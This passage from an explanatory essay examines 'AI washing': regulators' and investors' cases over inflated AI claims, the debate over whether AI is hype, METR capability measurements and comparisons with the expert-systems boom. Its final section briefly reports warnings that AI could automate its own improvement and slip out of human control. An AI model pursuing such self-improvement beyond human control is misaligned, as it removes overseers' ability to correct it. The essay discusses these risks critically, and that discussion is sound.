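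| accessiBe | An AI tool that would make any website meet accessibility standards | It failed on basics such as menus and headings | $1 million |
| Workado | A detector that recognised AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy | An independent test on general text found 53 per cent | Order, no payment |

The Workado case shows that the AI label matters little to the FTC. Workado's detector was a trained model, but it had been trained on academic writing and the company advertised it for all kinds of writing. The IntelliVision case is more relevant to relabelling, because the FTC treated a statement about training data as a factual claim that a company must be able to prove. A vendor who says a fixed rule "learned from millions of customers" would be making the same kind of claim.

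The FTC's case over "Active Listening" also followed this pattern. In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group was offering advertisers a service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations near phones and smart televisions. The FTC's orders against Cox and two other firms became final in August 2026, and the three paid $930,000 in total. Investigators can check whether such a service can hear conversations without deciding what AI is.

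Since 2024 the FTC has become more lenient towards companies whose AI tools could be misused, but it still pursues those that make false claims. In December 2025, under Andrew Ferguson, it set aside its order against Rytr, saying the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. That order had concerned what users might do with the tool, not any claim the company made about it. The FTC has kept bringing deception cases, including an August 2025 suit against Air AI, which sold software that would supposedly replace sales staff.

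State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, over its claim of less than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that states now concentrate on AI products presented as substitutes for licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers, drawing on an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Its main example is Pennsylvania's action against the chatbot company Character.AI.

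### What the SEC is looking for now

The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, down from 456 the year before and 583 in 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Those totals don't show how many involved AI. The law firm expects enforcement to increase again, with a focus on fraud and on harm to ordinary investors.

David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) places his remarks in the context of investors' fears of an AI bubble and of circular deals. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) quotes Woodcock as saying, "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material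 information." Reuters did not name any company the agency was examining. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency is looking for at least two kinds of fraud: scams that use AI to trick people on social media, and companies' failure to disclose their use of AI properly.

This concern is wider than Gensler's warning against firms claiming AI they do not have, because a company could describe its technology accurately and still mislead investors about who is paying for it.

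Two non-binding documents mentioned by EconoTimes matter more for relabelling. In June 2024 SEC staff said they would check whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025 the agency's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI in their reports. If this were required, an insurer that calls its 1998 regression "AI" would have to write a definition that includes it, and investors could judge the claim for themselves.

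### Investors' own lawsuits

Cornerstone Research and Stanford Law School, which track shareholder class actions, counted seven related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. These include suits about business prospects as well as technology. Clyde & Co's *The fine print of AI hype* (2025) describes suits from early 2025 in which investors complained that a company had misrepresented its ability to profit from AI. Investors can bring such a suit even if the company's AI is genuine.

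Most companies sued by investors respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes the investors' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so letting a case proceed is not a finding that the company lied. In the early rulings, judges have mostly dismissed claims based on general praise and allowed those based on statements of fact.

In September 2023 a federal judge in Ohio held that Upstart, a lending company that uses machine learning to judge borrowers, was engaging in puffery when it called its model "fairly magical". But the judge let investors pursue claims over the company's statements that the model could respond quickly to changes in the economy, statements that later events could contradict. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed part of a suit against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods such as furniture,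 to proceed. Investors alleged that the company did not use AI in logistics in the way its share-offering documents described.

A 2024 suit against Oddity Tech, which sells cosmetics online, raises the relabelling question more directly. It followed a report by a short seller, a firm that profits when a share price falls. The report cited former employees who said the company's AI was little more than a questionnaire. A questionnaire that matches answers to products by fixed rules would be a rulebook, but the same questionnaire could feed its answers to a trained model. The short seller also had a financial reason to describe the AI as it did.

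### Europe and Britain

European regulators have punished far less, although the law lets them act. In Germany, competitors and consumer groups can sue over misleading advertising, and courts consider the impression an advertisement leaves on its audience. The law firm CMS's *Avoiding AI-washing* applies this to a washing machine that uses fixed rules to choose a programme from sensor readings, and concludes that the machine does not meet the definition of AI because a person decided in advance what each reading should trigger. CMS also thinks a skin-cancer program that runs on a trained neural network could mislead if it does not keep learning, because customers might expect it to.

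CMS makes the clearest legal argument that relabelling is unlawful, and its test for AI is stricter than the one in the EU's AI Act. CMS requires a system to be adaptive, which the Act does not, so a regression with frozen weights would fail the test along with the washing machine. But both examples are hypothetical, and CMS says only that German consumer groups will probably start to act on a larger scale. In May 2025, Clyde & Co likewise found no German case law on criminal liability for AI washing.

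In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority criticised a photo-editing app's advertisement for exaggerating what the app's AI could do. The authority can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot fine the advertiser. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

### Has anyone been punished for calling a rulebook AI?

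No regulator or court seems to have punished a company simply for calling a regression or a rulebook AI. The closest case is Global Predictions, but the SEC relied on the company's lack of evidence for its claims and did not classify its algorithms. In Nate's case, the allegation about bots is secondary, and no jury has heard it yet. Evolv's settlement with the FTC concerned what its weapons scanners could detect.

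The lack of cases does not make the practice lawful. Regulators have limited staff and prefer claims they can disprove with a company's own records. A relabelled tool that works also produces few angry customers. A dispute over the definition of AI would be awkward for the SEC, because Gensler, as its chair, described AI broadly enough to include a regression. A rule the agency proposed in 2023 on the use of predictive technology was so broad that one of its commissioners, Hester Peirce, warned it would cover "spreadsheets, commonly used software, math formulas, statistical tools", as Ropes & Gray's *Decoding the SEC's First AI-Washing Enforcement Actions* (2024) reports. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025, but a defence lawyer could still quote it.

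The vagueness of the term "AI" protects sellers best where the other side has to prove intent. A founder on trial for calling a fitted regression "AI" could cite Mitchell's textbook and the OECD's definition, and a jury would have trouble finding that the founder knew the statement was false. In a private suit, investors would also have to show that the label mattered to them, which is hard if the product performed as promised.

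Vagueness protects sellers less well in consumer cases. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a seller whose words have more than one reasonable meaning is responsible if one of those meanings is false, even if most customers did not understand the words that way. A lawyer could therefore concede that some textbooks count a hand-written rule as AI and still argue that buyers reasonably expected the software to learn. The FTC would want evidence of that expectation, such as a survey of small businesses that bought "AI-powered" software. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff called AI an ambiguous term with many possible definitions, but warned companies against baseless claims that a product uses it.

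Competitors may have the strongest reason to bring a test case. American law lets a company sue a rival for false advertising. A company whose churn model learns from data loses sales when a rival sells a fixed rule under the same AI label, and its engineers could recognise the difference.

A seller who calls a fitted regression "AI" currently runs little legal risk, and one who calls a hand-written rule "AI" runs somewhat more. The risk rises sharply if the seller adds any detail that a buyer could check. A vendor who claims that its hand-written rule "gets smarter every month" is in much the same position as Delphia, and an investigator could disprove the claim by finding out when somebody last changed the rule.

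## Does relabelling show that AI itself is hype?

Some products sold as AI were actually run by people in call centres, and others only calculated weighted sums. But over the same period, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for decades, so these products don't support some critics' conclusion that "artificial intelligence" is nothing but a sales pitch.

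### The case that "AI" is a marketing term

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that the term "artificial intelligence" mainly serves the companies selling it. Bender explains the reasoning in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate and match photographs of faces are separate systems. Giving them one name suggests a single machine that does all these things, which would seem able to learn anything.

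Chatbots strengthen the illusion because people imagine a mind behind the text, as they must when working out what a human speaker means. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this with ELIZA, his 1966 chatbot, which followed simple rules such as answering "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" His secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Bender thinks today's language models produce the same effect by more complex means, and that the shared name "AI" lets salespeople "borrow the effect of the parlour trick" for other products.

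This is a good account of how relabelling could influence a buyer, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about chatbots and hiring scores.

Haigh's history supports part of the argument. According to TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, a summary of an interview, Haigh sees AI as a brand whose contents keep changing, and thinks the name creates expectations that the technology struggles to meet. But a brand can cover poor products in one decade and good ones in another, so its history doesn't show whether the current products work.

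The critics' premise also makes it harder for them to condemn AI as a whole. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that protesting against "AI" as a single thing reinforces corporate hype, because the term doesn't refer to any one coherent thing. If they are right, "AI is a con" has the same fault as "AI will cure disease", since each makes one claim about many unrelated programs.

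### What the strongest systems can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, the same kind of formula as the phone company's regression, to estimate the system's chance of success at any task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the system's "time horizon" as the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

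In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which could turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

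An AI system with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on METR's tasks that take people 27 hours, and it can't necessarily do other jobs of that length. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear tests of success. The people METR times know no more about the project than a new employee would.

The mathematical results are easier to interpret. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any set of yes-or-no answers satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof. In November, as Scott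 Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s and an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

These results rebut part of Bender's argument. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, so fluent prose cannot get a bad proof accepted. One general-purpose language model can also translate, write software and work on proofs, which weakens the claim that such abilities always belong to separate, purpose-built systems. Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece about the summer's announcements, that AI's mathematical results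 were less novel than they looked, but the autumn's proofs have made that complaint out of date.

Bender's case is stronger for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The weakness is shrinking, since the newest models' test designs are "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year ago.

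The difference has a technical cause. Developers improve models by repeatedly rewarding them for correct answers, and this works best when a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Transformative but slow

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between the critics and the enthusiasts. They sort opinions by how seriously someone takes AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to a capable system changing society. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, because they expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues note that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this assumption,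 and so concentrate on slowing the technology down. A different group takes the obstacles seriously but treats existing professions and rules as fixed.

Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs faster but clinical trials would still take years, so the next step is to ask whether testing could also become faster and more efficient.

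They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the experiment as models improve, which makes sense because later models may succeed.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, are two of the best-known critics of fake AI products. They also believe that advanced AI will change society, and they see no contradiction between these views. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet.

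Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, reject a different middle ground, the idea that people can use these systems responsibly while admitting the harm they do. They object to the systems as a whole, the companies behind them, and the governments those companies influence. Someone could accept all of METR's measurements and still agree with Bender and Muldowney, because their objection doesn't depend on whether the technology works.

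### Two bad inferences

Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 products sold as AI and finds that 300 run on hand-written rules. That is useful information about those 300 sellers, but it would be evidence that the strongest AI systems don't work only if relabelling were more common when they don't work than when they do. There is little reason to think so. Sellers use the AI label because buyers value it, and buyers may value it because the technology is excellent or because they have read excited headlines. If 300 relabelled products are equally likely either way, someone who was 50% confident that the strongest systems work should still be 50% confident after seeing the result.

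Earlier booms show that a label can be a poor guide to a technology's value. Some companies that adopted dot-com names had little online business, yet the internet went on to transform commerce. Expert-system shells were real AI and still disappointed many buyers.

Relabelling undermines evidence about how widely companies use AI, because Karasan's count of company filings and most surveys cannot distinguish a renamed regression from a new system. The possibility that relabelling is common is therefore a reason to trust adoption figures less, but it gives no new reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked.

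Sellers make the opposite mistake, or encourage it. A vendor might tell the phone company that AI now answers questions that mathematicians could not, so it can surely predict which customers will leave. But the vendor's product may contain no such AI, or may use it only in a chatbot that discusses a score still calculated with the manager's old rule.

Predicting whether Ana will leave is a different kind of problem from proving a theorem, even with the strongest model. A proof needs only the question and known mathematics, and the system can discard failed attempts until one passes the checker. Her decision may depend on an offer that a rival company makes next month, which no model can find in the records, and the phone company can't try again after she has left.

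The inference from relabelling to AI itself being hype fails even inside the companies that build the models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's trend with the lengths of tasks that AI completes in OpenAI's and Google's own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam still calls the real abilities impressive. Because the comparison is between a forecast and untidy daily work, it gives reason to distrust the forecast, and even more reason to distrust a vendor who applied the forecast to customer records.

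### Comparing two booms

The expert-systems boom is the obvious precedent for a collapse. In *Implications for AI Research*, a paper for the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Ted Senator (2026) compares that boom with current enthusiasm for large language models.

| | Expert systems | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | More than $252 billion in 2024, for all corporate AI |
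| AAAI papers with the technology in the title | 8 in 1980, 9 in 1982 | 1 in 2022, 72 in 2024, 264 in 2025 |
| Where the knowledge comes from | Rules that people wrote by hand | Text from the internet, which nobody has checked |
| Whether people can inspect it | Yes, rule by rule | Hardly at all |
| Hardware | Special workstations, in small numbers | Special chips from some of the world's richest companies |

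The figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. A billion dollars in 1985 was worth about three billion in 2024, and the early conferences were much smaller. Even so, the present boom is many times larger.

Senator also finds similarities between the two booms. Both needed specialised hardware, and both attracted people who had a technology and were looking for a use for it. Expert systems also tended to handle only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnosed illnesses correctly did little for doctors, because diagnosis is a small part of their job. Kapoor and colleagues make much the same point about drug discovery, so the obstacle that held back expert systems in the 1980s may also slow today's AI, even though it is a stronger technology.

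Expert systems survived as one tool among many, with Oracle and other database companies building rule processing into their products. Senator expects something similar for language models and describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, money dries up and researchers avoid the name "AI", as happened after the 1980s. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can do. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. Senator hopes for slow deflation and thinks it is by far the most likely outcome, but does not rule out an explosion.

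Senator was writing soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which had made some people more sceptical that larger models would lead to general intelligence. The results of 2026 make the explosive ending more likely than it looked then. They also show that today's AI improves differently from expert systems, which matters more than the money. Expert systems improved only when somebody wrote more rules, so a buyer disappointed in 1987 had little reason to expect much better in 1988, whereas a buyer whose AI agent failed in 2025 has good reason to try again.

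These endings can also happen together. Investors could lose heavily on AI companies while the technology keeps improving, as happened with the internet after 2000. Vendors who relabelled rule engines as AI could lose customers while the strongest systems gain them.

### Business returns

Sceptics often point out that profits from AI have been slow to appear. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37 per cent of respondents to a global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. Only about 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of profit to AI and also called its impact significant. Meanwhile, the share of organisations expanding AI across the whole business rose from 38 to 44 per cent.

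This is good evidence against a vendor who promises quick profits, since most organisations that use AI don't report any profit from it. It is weaker evidence about progress over time, because a company whose gain grew from 1 per cent of profit to 4 per cent would give the same answer in both years. We would also expect a flat share if competitors all adopted the same tools and passed the savings on to customers.

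The answers are managers' estimates, not audited figures. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but people in the placebo experiments also credited an AI that did not exist. Some respondents may have been thinking of relabelled rule-based software. The survey therefore measures what organisations believe they have gained from whatever they call AI, not what the best systems can do.

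Kapoor and colleagues' view would predict large personal gains with little effect on company profits. It also fits McKinsey's finding that its most successful respondents had redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. However, well-run companies may simply be better at both redesigning work and succeeding with AI, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning work. Senator cites a harsher figure from an MIT project, that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing, but also recalls that expert-system projects often failed for reasons unrelated to the technology.

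About a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A phone company that can have an AI agent fit a regression to its own records has less reason to pay a vendor for a regression relabelled as AI.

### Are warnings about advanced AI hype too?

Some critics think that predictions of catastrophe are advertising in disguise, because a product powerful enough to end civilisation sounds like a good investment. AI companies' leaders do make grand claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) reports. The word usually refers to a point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. Gebru and Bender add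 that talk of "runaway" models shifts responsibility from the maker to the product. In their view, the hacking incidents of summer 2026 were fundamentally security failures. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) had already observed that some people in the debate were after business revenue and others were concerned with national security.

People's motives are a reason to check their claims, but they don't make the claims false. Many people who warn about AI also have nothing to sell. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction. By Spence's reasoning, a warning is more informative when someone gives up a job to make it than when it appears in a company's publicity, though a resignation can also bring attention. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, has no interest in flattering them. In *Big AI to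 humanity* (2026), he takes the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously but calls science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they don't lead to realistic policy.

Dismissing AI also has drawbacks. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage with AI and has ceded the debate about its dangers and benefits to the right.

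If hype means a claim that goes beyond its evidence, each warning needs to be checked separately. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes how optimists used METR's chart to announce that general intelligence was close, and others to announce the apocalypse. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely AI is to take over.

A more direct attempt at measurement came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to a blogger's commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably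 explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz warned that AI might fully automate its own improvement within a year, and that this would be likely to kill everyone.

The doubling is an estimate from an outside group that saw internal evidence. Predicting extinction from it requires more assumptions, such as that the acceleration continues and that people lose control of the resulting systems. METR's measurement doesn't test those assumptions, and Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle. The evidence for the first part of the warning is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the last, but this doesn't prove that the danger is imaginary.

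Outsiders can't fully check even the first part. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, and it reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had also recently sold shares to the public, and investors may welcome news of faster research as much as other people fear it. Letting a second independent group examine the same evidence would test the charge of hype better than any argument about who benefits from the warning.
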